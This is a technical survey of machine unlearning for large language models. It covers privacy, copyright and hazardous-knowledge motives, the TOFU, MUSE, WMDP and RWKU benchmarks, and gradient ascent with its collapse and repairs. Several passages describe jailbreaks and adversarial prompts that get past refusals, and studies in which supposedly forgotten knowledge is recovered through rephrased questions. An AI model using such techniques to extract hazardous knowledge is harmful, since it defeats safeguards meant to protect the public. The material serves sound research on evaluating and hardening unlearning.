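# Unlearning methods for large language models

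## What unlearning asks of a trained language model

Machine unlearning methods aim to make a trained large language model lose chosen knowledge while keeping its other abilities. The knowledge may be a person's private details, the text of a copyrighted book, or expertise that would help someone build a weapon. A developer could in principle retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted material. For a large model that usually costs too much, so most researchers look for a cheaper way to change the existing model.

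For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained language models on the result. One invented author is Hina Ameen, a geology author from Karachi. Suppose a developer must make a model forget Hina Ameen but keep everything else it knows about literature, including the other 199 invented authors, real authors, and the rules of the sonnet.

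### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and is trained to predict each token from the ones before it. Each layer of the network computes an activation for every token, a vector of numbers that the next layer takes as input. After the last layer, the model gives each possible next token a score called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total.

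The training loss measures how badly the model predicted the real text. For a sequence of T tokens it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. If the model gives "Hina" a probability of 0.9 at the point where the name comes, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6. Gradient descent works out, for every weight at once, which direction of change would lower the loss, takes a small step that way, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is more of the same procedure on a smaller, chosen dataset, and it is how Maini and colleagues put the invented authors into their models.

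Models store facts in some sense, but nothing in this procedure gives Hina Ameen's birthplace its own location. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) treats a fact as a mapping, such as from "George Washington, birth year" to "1732", stored somewhere in the parameters. It cites earlier findings that a model's storage capacity grows in proportion to its parameter count. According to *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a network trained on more concepts than it has room for must encode them in overlapping directions, which is known as superposition. This account fits the data under stated assumptions, but other accounts might fit too. If it is roughly right, any change to the weights that weakens recall of one author's birthplace will also slightly disturb whatever overlaps with it.

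A database row can be deleted on its own. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write that there is no way to cleanly identify, target and delete a training example from a model's parameters. Deleting the example from the training dataset works only before training has spread its effects.

### Three reasons to make a model forget

Privacy was the first motivation for unlearning. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Many machine learning researchers think this right covers models trained on that data, although Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers and regulators have not settled this. The EDPB (2024), the board that brings together Europe's privacy regulators, concluded that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous. In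 2021 the Korean chatbot Iruda generated real people's home addresses and bank account numbers, and a lawsuit followed. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the company challenged the decision in court and won, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) recount in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

Copyright is the second motive for unlearning. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in its case against OpenAI over song lyrics. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court considered both the model's memorization of the lyrics and their delivery to users to be acts of reproduction. On that reasoning, a filter that blocks the lyrics from the model's output would seem to address the delivery but not the memorization.

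The third motive is to remove hazardous knowledge. Developers mostly rely on training models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts (jailbreaks) that get around the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning is safer because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that the model lacks. They concede that unlearning can also remove useful knowledge, since much scientific knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, helps defenders as well as attackers. They suggest giving vetted professionals access to the unrestricted model.

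### Matching a model that never saw the data, or removing an ability

A deletion request has a fairly exact definition of success. The developer starts with the original model, the one before unlearning. The forget set holds examples of what the model should lose, here the 20 questions and answers about Hina Ameen. The retain set holds examples of what it should keep. The ideal result is the retrained model, which the same training procedure would have produced if it had run from the start without the forget set.

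Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the formal version. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data yield different models. Unlearning is therefore exact when the probability distribution over unlearned models equals the distribution over retrained ones. A common relaxation borrows from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. Write Θ′ for the unlearned model and Θ_R for the retrained one. For every set S of possible models,

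$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both close to zero, no test can reliably tell which of the two procedures produced a given model. Proofs of this kind exist mainly for simpler systems such as classifiers. In work on language models, the retrained model serves mostly as something to compare against, where anyone can afford to train it.

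Under this standard, a lower score on the forgotten questions is not always better. If asked to name a geology author from Karachi, the retrained model would presumably still give a plausible name, and part of it would occasionally be right. A model that refuses every such question therefore behaves differently from the retrained model it is supposed to match.

Hazardous knowledge does not fit the definition. No one can list the documents that taught a model enough virology to be dangerous, and a model retrained without the most alarming papers might still learn the same ability from textbooks. The developer wants to remove the ability, whatever its source, and must decide where that ability ends, which no dataset specifies. Yoon and colleagues ask, for example, whether a model that must forget bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too.

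Removing the influence of training data does not guarantee removing an ability, or the other way round. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs of him. Yoon and colleagues imagine the reverse case, a model whose developer trained it on someone else's mathematical reasoning without permission. Blocking the model from repeating those solutions does little to remove their influence if the general skill they taught remains. The retraining standard requires removing that skill too, unless a model retrained without the solutions would have it anyway.

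For privacy and copyright, the goal is generally to match a model retrained without the data, while for safety it is to remove an ability. Copyright work sometimes aims to remove an ability too. In 2023, for example, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a model forget all Harry Potter content, whether it had learned it from the novels, blogs or news articles.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for the retraining standard and to call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. They rightly object that a test that only counts wrong answers gives a good score to a model that refuses to answer, whatever its weights still contain. However, the narrow usage has not become standard. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines the task to include both data influence and capabilities, and the survey by Xu and colleagues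 also keeps the broad sense. The broad sense is practical because people usually ask for a fact to be removed, and often nobody knows which training records the model learned it from.

### From a reversed loss to a shared objective

The idea is older than language models. More than two decades ago, Gert Cauwenberghs and Tomaso Poggio worked out how to remove a training example from a support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang took up the problem in 2015 and called it unlearning. Later researchers designed training procedures that reduce the computation needed for deletion, because only part of the system has to be retrained. Those procedures must be in place before training begins, so they can't be used on existing language models.

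In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied unlearning to specific passages of text in language models, which they say had not been done before. They raised the training loss described above on the target passages. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no more readily than text it had never seen, a rough stand-in for the retraining standard. On GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, they removed 32 passages at a time, each 200 tokens long. In the 2.7-billion-parameter version, their measure of how much of a passage an attacker could extract fell from 70.4% to 1.6%, while average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. They estimated that this took about one 3.5-millionth of the computation needed for retraining. The 125-million-parameter version lost much more of its ability,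 with accuracy dropping from 43.4% to 39.9% and its score on dialogue tasks from 9.4 to 2.6.

Their loss contained no term for what the model should keep. Researchers now usually add one, and Liu and colleagues give a common formulation, which in slightly more general notation is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\big[\ell_f(x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\big[\ell_r(x;\theta)\big]$$

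Here D_f is the forget set and D_r is the retain set. The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model behaves as though the target were gone, and each method defines it differently. The retain loss ℓ_r is typically either the ordinary prediction loss or a measure of how far the model's probabilities have drifted from the original model's. The weight λ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss, and it is zero if there is no retain set. Xu and colleagues include an optional third term that penalizes straying too far from the original model.

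The two losses often conflict. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) explains that the retain loss pushes the model to make the retain text more likely, while the forget loss often pushes it to make the forget text less likely, and the two texts share much of their wording. A sentence about where Hina Ameen grew up and what she writes consists mostly of words that the model needs for every other author.

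What counts as forgetting differs between methods. Gradient ascent, which Jang and colleagues used, lowers the probability of the forget text. Preference-based methods treat that text as a rejected answer and train the model to favor it less than the original model did. Other methods disrupt the activations that the unwanted material produces inside the network, so that later layers can't use them. Some train the model to give a replacement answer, such as "I don't know" or an invented alternative. Some researchers estimate what the forget data contributed to the weights and subtract it. Others look for the layers, neurons or weights that store a fact and edit or prune only those. Some methods also train the model to resist attempts to restore the knowledge. Prompts and filters control the model's input or output without changing its weights.

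Researchers disagree on three points about what unlearning achieves. One is what changes inside the model. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly named Hina Ameen before unlearning. Afterward, it replied that "the full name of the author is not mentioned", followed by the stray string "sierpina". We can't tell from this reply whether the name has left the weights or the model has only stopped producing it, which is called suppression. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a controlled Microsoft Research study in which models appeared to have forgotten under standard tests, but not when the researchers changed the questions and chose their prompts strategically.

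It is also unclear whether results carry over to harder settings, such as a long run of deletion requests, models that reason at length before answering, or models that process images. Jang and colleagues found early evidence that the setting matters. Forgetting 128 passages at once badly damaged their models, but forgetting them in four batches of 32 did almost no harm.

Researchers still disagree about how far a method can remove its target without harming other knowledge, especially closely related knowledge. By 2024 they could measure this on public benchmarks, including TOFU, WMDP and *MUSE* (2024). Maini and colleagues tested four baseline methods on their benchmark, TOFU, and judged none effective, because the methods could not remove a model's knowledge of some invented authors without making it worse on the rest.

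## Choosing what to forget and building the tests

Before choosing a method, a developer has to decide what the model should forget. For Harry Potter, this could be the text of the novels or all knowledge of the character. *MUSE* uses the novels as its forget set and pages from a fan wiki about them as its retain set. Under this setup, a model that can no longer name a spell has lost something it should have kept. Eldan and Russinovich wanted to remove all Harry Potter content, so the same model would be a success for them.

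When the target is a person, it is hard to decide which related facts the model should also forget. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses the novelist Stephen King as an example. After forgetting him, a model should be unable to answer who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still be able to answer who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Maini and colleagues call forgetting a whole person entity-level forgetting, and distinguish it from instance-level forgetting, where the model loses the answer to one question about a person and keeps the rest.

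A capability has no fixed list of facts to forget. When the goal is to protect privacy or copyright, a method can reasonably train on the same passages that the developer will later test. Li and colleagues instead withhold their test questions from the method, because they want it to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge after seeing only a sample of documents.

### How the four tests work

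| Test | Target | Text supplied for unlearning | What should survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | Questions and answers about them | The other invented authors, real authors, world facts |
| MUSE | News articles or the Harry Potter novels | The articles or novels | Other news articles or the fan wiki |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Research papers and GitHub documents | General knowledge and fluent conversation |
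| RWKU | 200 famous people | None | Closely related facts and general abilities |

Maini and colleagues invented their authors so that fine-tuning would be a model's only source of knowledge about them. It is then cheap to produce the retrained model, by fine-tuning the same base model on the other authors alone. Their main measurement is the truth ratio, which compares how probable the model finds wrong and right answers to a question *q*:

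$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here ã is a paraphrase of the right answer, and A is a set of five wrong answers with similar wording. The metric uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. The exponents correct for the length of each answer. For example, one question is about the main genre of the invented author Carmen Montenegro, which is historical fiction. If the wrong genres have an average length-adjusted probability of 0.3 and the right one has 0.6, the truth ratio is 0.5. A model trained without any data about her should give the right and wrong answers similar probabilities, so its ratio should usually be closer to 1.

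Forget quality compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. The evaluator computes the truth ratio for every question in the forget set under both models, which gives two distributions, and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions,

$$D=\sup_r\,\lvert F_{\text{unlearned}}(r)-F_{\text{retrained}}(r)\rvert$$

and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two distributions were really the same. That p-value is the forget quality. A low value shows that the models differ, while a high one means only that the test found no clear difference. Two authors supply just 40 questions and twenty supply 400, so a difference of the same size is harder to detect in the smaller setting, and scores from the two settings are not comparable. The four baselines of Maini and colleagues never reached 0.05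 even with two authors. Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported 0.99 in that setting. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, left TOFU out of their experiments partly because the p-value hardly separates methods once it exceeds 0.1.

Model utility measures what the model has kept. It combines three metrics, each calculated separately for questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts. The metrics are the probability of the right answer, the truth ratio (rescaled so that higher is better) and ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model's answer reproduces in the same order. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, which a single bad result pulls down sharply. If eight of them are 0.8 and one is 0.05, the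 ordinary average is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is 0.30. Both model utility and forget quality are needed because, with larger forget sets, some baselines reached high forget quality only once the model had become unusable.

*MUSE* also compares against a retrained model, but on real text. It uses news articles published after the release of Llama 2, which is then fine-tuned on them. Three of its six criteria represent the data owner's interests. The model should not continue a passage word for word, answer questions about the passage's content, or reveal that it was trained on the passage. The other three represent the deployer's interests. The model should stay useful, and the unlearning method should handle large forget sets and successive requests.

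A score of zero is not the goal for the first two. On the news set, the original model scored 58.4 out of 100 for reproducing passages, and the retrained model still scored 20.8, because anyone who knows how news reads can guess some of the words. For the third criterion, an evaluator estimates how often a random forgotten passage looks less familiar to the model than a random passage it never saw. Call this A. Privacy leakage is then

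$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{retrained}}}$$

A was 0.47 for the retrained model, close to chance, and almost zero for the original model, a leakage of about −100%. Large positive leakage is also a failure. If a model assigns a passage a much lower probability than ordinary unseen text, an observer can infer that someone tried to remove it.

WMDP uses four-choice questions rather than passages to reproduce. Li and colleagues paid over $200,000 to have experts write and check 4,157 of them. The version now in use is smaller. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) lists 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists 408 on chemistry. Because publishing instructions for making a weapon would be dangerous, the experts used a proxy and asked about knowledge that precedes the dangerous knowledge, is closely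 related to it or forms one component of it. Unlearning succeeds if the model's accuracy on WMDP falls to near 25%, the level of guessing, with little loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

Some evidence supports the proxy. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and their models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. But they concede that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

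RWKU comes closest to an ordinary request to forget someone. Jin and colleagues supply only the target's name and a short description. They argue that handing over private text for unlearning could leak it again, and that nobody can find every training document about a famous person. Their 13,131 test prompts about the targets include fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and nine kinds of adversarial prompt, such as role play or asking in another language. Another 11,379 prompts cover neighboring facts. RWKU has no retrained model for comparison, so lower scores on the target always count as better.

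Since most methods need text to train on, Jin and colleagues had the original model write descriptions of each person. With gradient ascent on Llama 3, scores on the target fell about as much with these descriptions (from 79.6 to 41.9) as with Wikipedia text (to 41.4). Scores on neighboring facts fell less with the model's descriptions, from 90.7 to 79.0, than with Wikipedia text, which lowered them to 68.1. Jin and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia pages contained more material that had little to do with the target.

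### What belongs in the retain set

The retain set shows the method which knowledge to preserve. When Maini and colleagues used gradient ascent plus a retain loss to remove ten invented authors from Llama 2, its answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply, those about real authors less so, and those about world facts hardly at all. Since the knowledge closest to the removed material suffered most, examples of it seem the most useful to include in the retain set. They also make the fairest test, provided that the method has not trained on them. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) therefore keeps 400 TOFU questions out of unlearning and uses them only for evaluation.

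Li and colleagues had trouble applying this advice. They had collected ordinary biology and computing texts as retain sets, but their method worked better with Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects, because related text tended to teach the model again what it was supposed to forget. With the Wikipedia articles, however, the model lost introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous material. Retain sets still vary between papers. *Forget What Comes Next* uses the general biology papers, while *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses Wikipedia articles, so two WMDP results can differ because of the retain set alone.

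One passage in the WMDP biology forget set, which Pal and colleagues reprint, recounts how scientists have used adenoviruses to deliver vaccines since the 1980s. It lists diseases for which they have tested this, including measles, malaria and influenza. The passage is ordinary medical history, but Li and colleagues treat the engineering of such viral carriers as a hazardous topic because they think wide public access to it could do harm. A passage like this could go on to describe a laboratory procedure for altering a virus.

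If the developer puts the whole passage in the forget set and uses gradient ascent, every word contributes to the loss, so "measles" and "vaccine" become less likely in this context along with the steps of the procedure. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles would do little to reverse this. Training on a paper about vaccine trials would do more, but it might also restore some of the knowledge the procedure relies on. The developer could instead put only the last sentence in the forget set. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) automates a finer version of this idea by masking noun phrases in a passage and scoring how important each later token is to the target knowledge.

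No way of dividing the text settles every case. After unlearning, the model should still know which diseases the vaccines were for, but should do no better than chance on questions about the procedure. Both sentences depend on knowing how an adenovirus enters a cell, so someone has to decide whether a wrong answer to a question about that counts as success or as damage.

The overlap also exists inside the model, where ordinary and hazardous knowledge may share activations. Earlier studies varied the data or the method, which made the effect of this overlap hard to isolate. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) held both fixed and compared models that differed in how far they entangled the two kinds of knowledge. Unlearning did more damage to the knowledge the model should keep when the two were more entangled.

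### How much text, and how familiar the facts

Unlearning on these benchmarks does not require a large forget set. Pal and colleagues used random portions of the WMDP forget set to unlearn hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, a small open model. They used RMU, a method from Li and colleagues that disrupts activations. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from about 65% to 30.5% with the full set and to 28.0% with a random 5% of it. MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to 57.5% and 56.7% respectively. Results were similar with a preference-based method and on the MUSE data. More sophisticated ways of choosing the examples hardly improved on random choice.

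The small sets needed more passes through the data. With 1% of the text, RMU took over 70 passes to match what the full set achieved in one. That is at least 70% as many training examples as a single full pass, so the small sets reduce the amount of distinct text needed rather than the amount of training.

Pal and colleagues then had another language model pick out the words most closely tied to biosecurity and unlearned on those words alone. After 300 passes, this achieved most of the effect. They conclude that a small number of keywords drives unlearning on this benchmark and that its documents are highly redundant. A low WMDP score may therefore not mean that a body of knowledge has been removed. When given the start of a sentence from the forget set about the bacteria that cause urinary infections, all the unlearned models continued with gibberish. With the small sets, the knowledge in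 some cases returned faster when the model later trained on unrelated material such as math problems.

How often a fact appears in the training data can also affect how well it is unlearned. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, showing them one group of people ten times as often as the rest. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn where people worked. Accuracy on direct questions fell below 20% for both frequent and rare people. When completing a biography, however, the models kept about 20 points more accuracy for the frequent people. The gap between the two kinds of test widened in larger models.

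The same pattern held for real facts in OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, so it was possible to count how often a country and its capital, or a book and its author, appeared close together. The frequent facts were at least 100 times as common as the rare ones. For the same loss of general ability, the model still recalled frequent facts more often than rare ones when questions were rephrased. Where the model stopped giving the answer, its performance at judging the same answer true or false stayed above 99%.

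This affects which benchmark to trust for which purpose. TOFU's fictitious authors appear only in a short round of fine-tuning, while RWKU's celebrities appear all over the web. Maini and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that deletion requests will mostly come from people who appear in few documents, and for such people Krishnan and colleagues' results are encouraging. For famous books or textbook science, TOFU probably makes unlearning look too easy. Work on models that process images supports this suspicion. In *PULSE* (2025), removing fine-tuned knowledge reduced general ability by at most about 10%, while removing knowledge from the original training reduced it by over 90%. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuned knowledge disappears much more quickly.

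### When small changes to the questions change the result

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, argue that benchmark scores overstate what unlearning achieves. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested forgetting and retention with separate sets of questions. A method can do well on such a test by detecting which set a question belongs to. Real questions often combine material to be forgotten with material to be retained, so the researchers tested questions of this kind. These were in plain English, stayed on the benchmark's topic and used no jailbreaks.

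One test on TOFU paired a question about Nikolai Abilov, an author in the forget set, with one about Adwoa Ampomah, whom the model should remember, in the same prompt. The retrained model gave a wrong answer about Abilov and the right one about Ampomah. A model trained to decline questions about forgotten authors refused to answer either. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions, let both through and named Abilov. The pairing hardly affected plain gradient ascent, although that method's retention score was already lower.

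Their change to WMDP was even smaller. They replaced one wrong option in harmless MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget set. The right answer was still there, and the original model generally did slightly better than before. The RMU-unlearned model's accuracy fell by 28%, to near chance. This fits Pal and colleagues' finding about keywords, since a single word from the hazardous vocabulary was enough to disrupt the model's answers to unrelated questions.

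Thaker and colleagues also showed how easily a method can fit the test. Their filter returns a refusal whenever a TOFU question or answer contains a forgotten author's name. It correctly handled at least 99.7% of forget questions and every retain question. In an early version of ECO, the classifier for WMDP had learned to rely on the word "college", which was part of a phrase that the testing software put before many of the harmless questions. Without that phrase, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 37%.

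These results are not equally strong evidence against the benchmarks. The name filter succeeds only if refusals count as forgetting. It leaves the truth ratio undefined, so it doesn't undermine forget quality as Maini and colleagues define it. The paired questions are stronger evidence because the retrained model passes them. The "SARS-CoV-2" result is evidence of collateral damage, but it doesn't show whether the hazardous knowledge is still there. Users of the benchmarks are also partly at fault. Li and colleagues had warned that testing on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety, but several later papers used it as their only test.

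RWKU already tested knowledge in more than one format, which addresses the complaint that benchmarks use only one. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 to say it did not know about a person, its score on direct questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. Another of Thaker and colleagues' objections does apply to RWKU's neighbor questions, which assume that a model can forget the target and keep every neighboring fact. A model that had never read about Stephen King might also know less about the film of *The Shining*.

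*BLUR* (2025) adds queries that combine a forget question with a retain question, 400 for TOFU and 200 for Harry Potter. It finds that unlearned models give much less of the information they should have kept when they answer these queries than when they answer the retain question alone. By late 2026 some researchers routinely report results on combined queries, as *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) does for TOFU. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) introduces tests of whether forgetting holds up when a question requires several steps of reasoning. *K-Bench* (2026) argues that TOFU, MUSE and WMDP each test only one output channel, and extends testing to models that work as agents.

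Another fix is to test the metrics themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) checks whether a metric separates models trained on the target knowledge from models that weren't, and whether it holds steady when someone compresses the model or trains it further. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extended this to 20 metrics, using 30 models that had seen the forget data and 30 that had not. The paper's own metric, which is based on the model's internal activations, ranked first. These tests require models known to lack the target knowledge. Researchers can easily train such models when the target is a set of invented authors, but for hazardous biology they would have to know which documents to leave out.

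## Gradient ascent, its collapse and the balance with retained knowledge

If gradient descent taught a model a passage, the obvious way to remove it is to run the same procedure backwards. Gradient ascent does this by moving the weights, at each step, in the direction that raises the training loss L on the forget set D_f:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta; D_f)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A developer who can already fine-tune a model only has to change a sign. The method needs no second model, no replacement answers and, in its plain form, no retain set, and it acts directly on the text to be removed. The rationale, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Negative Preference Optimization*, is that training lowered the loss on the forget set, so raising it should approximately undo that part of the training. This argument is loose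 because the model learned the forget set mixed in with everything else, and ascent does not retrace the original training steps.

In early experiments by Jang and colleagues, the larger models lost little benchmark accuracy, and some runs improved a score, by as much as 10.1 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The loss of accuracy also depended on which text was unlearned. When the 1.3-billion-parameter model unlearned eight passages at a time, average accuracy fell by 0.4 points for emails from the company Enron but by 4.5 points for background sections of patents.

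Benchmark accuracy did not reflect all of the damage. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) also measured the perplexity of the same GPT-Neo models on general text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. Forgetting 32 passages raised it from 17.8 to 577.8 in the smallest model and from 10.4 to 17.9 in the largest, even though the largest model's accuracy had hardly changed.

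Maini and colleagues ran ascent on TOFU for five passes over the forget set, using Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. Models began to write gibberish after as few as two passes when they had ten or twenty authors to forget. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* later repeated the test with a penalty for drifting from the original model on retained text. Llama's model utility still fell from 0.63 to 0.54 with two authors and to zero with ten or twenty.

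### Why the model collapses

Suppose the forget set contains a sentence saying that Hina Ameen comes from Karachi, and the model gives "Karachi" the probability p at that point. Ascent lowers log p. Cha and colleagues work out how strongly this pushes on the logit z of each possible next token v:

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if } v \text{ is "Karachi"}\\ -p_v & \text{for any other token}\end{cases}$$

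Ordinary training has the same factor 1 − p, which shrinks the gradient as the model learns. Once the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that token's logit has a magnitude of only 0.01. In gradient ascent, p falls, so the gradient grows as the model forgets. Its magnitude is 0.1 at p = 0.9, when the model still reliably produces the fact, and 0.99 at p = 0.01, when it almost never does.

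The objective also never reaches a minimum. The loss on "Karachi" is 4.6 at a probability of one in a hundred, 13.8 at one in a million and 27.6 at one in a trillion. The model is about equally unlikely to name the city in all three cases, yet each drop in probability greatly improves the objective. Zhang and colleagues show that in a simple classifier, every step on an already forgotten example still moves the output by a roughly constant amount, so the model's drift does not slow down. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) proves that in logistic regression, the gradient stays above a positive constant and ascent never converges.

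*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* attributes the collapse of gradient ascent to a factor of 1/p in the gradient, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token being unlearned. This factor is 100 at p = 0.01, but it overstates the size of the gradient because it multiplies the gradient of p itself. With respect to the token's logit, that gradient is p(1 − p), so the product is 1 − p, which approaches 1 as p falls. This does harm because the gradient stays near 1 even after the token has become very unlikely.

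This would matter less if the update affected only one sentence. In the last layer, the logit for "Karachi" is the dot product of a weight vector w, which belongs to that token, and the activation h for the current context. One ascent step changes w by −η(1 − p)h. In any other context, with activation h′, the same step therefore changes the logit for "Karachi" by

$$-\eta(1-p)\,h\cdot h'$$

If h = (1, 2) for the sentence about Hina Ameen and h′ = (2, 1) for a sentence about Pakistan's largest port, then h·h = 5 and h·h′ = 4, so each step does 80% as much damage to the harmless sentence as to the target. Earlier layers spread the damage further because all text passes through them. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* measured the effect of ascent on each part of Llama-2-7B and found much larger effects in the first third of the layers than in the middle and later ones.

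Zhang and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic collapse. When they removed ten TOFU authors, utility quickly dropped to zero. Forget quality improved briefly and then dropped too, because a model that writes gibberish doesn't resemble a retrained one.

### Stopping early and adding a retain loss

The simplest fix is to stop gradient ascent before the model collapses. Jang and colleagues stopped as soon as a model met their criterion for forgetting, which took about 17 passes for the smallest model and 11 for the largest. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) also describes ascent as often effective when the forget set is small and training lasts only a few passes. But models forget some examples faster than others, so by the time the slowest is forgotten, ascent has pushed the others much further than necessary. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues,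 2025) adds that researchers can make plain ascent look successful by trying many learning rates and stopping times, then reporting the best run. A developer can't choose the best run this way without a retrained model for comparison.

Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on a retain set D_r:

$$\min_\theta\; -L(\theta; D_f) + \lambda L(\theta; D_r)$$

Gradient difference, which adds a retain loss to gradient ascent, works better than ascent alone. For the smallest GPT-Neo model, Cha and colleagues found that perplexity rose to 54.2 with gradient difference, compared with 577.8 for ascent alone, and that forgetting took about five passes instead of 17. However, the retain loss cannot fall below zero, while the negated forget loss can fall without limit, so the total can keep improving even as the retain loss rises, provided that the forget loss rises faster. On TOFU, Maini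 and colleagues found that the two terms worked against each other. Utility fell sharply while forget quality improved, then partly recovered as forget quality declined. *LUME* (2025) warns that the result depends on the size of the retain set and may generalize poorly to new examples.

A KL penalty replaces the retain loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

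$$\min_\theta\; -L(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The ordinary retain loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that came next. If the original model gave "novelist" a probability of 0.6 and "poet" 0.3, the KL penalty preserves both probabilities. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* found that the KL penalty protected retained knowledge better than the ordinary retain loss, at least when combined with a preference-based forget loss. It does not prevent collapse, because the forget loss still has no lower bound, and the zero utility scores reported above came from runs that included this penalty. In one of Maini and colleagues' KL runs, the model was asked about the career plans of the invented author Raven Marais, and it made up a book series and then repeated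 the word "running".

### Making the push fade

Cha and colleagues change the forget loss itself. Their inverted hinge loss for one token is

$$\ell = 1 + p - p^\ast$$

where p* is the probability of the most likely token other than the target. It can't fall below zero, and it directs the update mainly at two tokens: it lowers the target and raises the runner-up. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* keeps the original loss but multiplies each token's contribution by p^α, where α is a positive number that the developer chooses. The resulting method, weighted gradient ascent, pays less attention to a token the less likely it becomes.

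The table shows how strongly each method pushes on the target's logit. For the weighted method, α is set to 1 and the weight is treated as fixed during each step. For the hinge loss, the runner-up is assumed to hold half of the remaining probability.

| Probability of the target token | Gradient ascent | Weighted gradient ascent | Inverted hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
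| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both repairs make the push weaken as the target token's probability falls. They amount to early stopping for each token separately, which solves the problem of examples being unlearned at different speeds. The experiments used an α of 5 or 7. With α = 5, the push has already dropped to 0.016 when the target's probability is 0.5.

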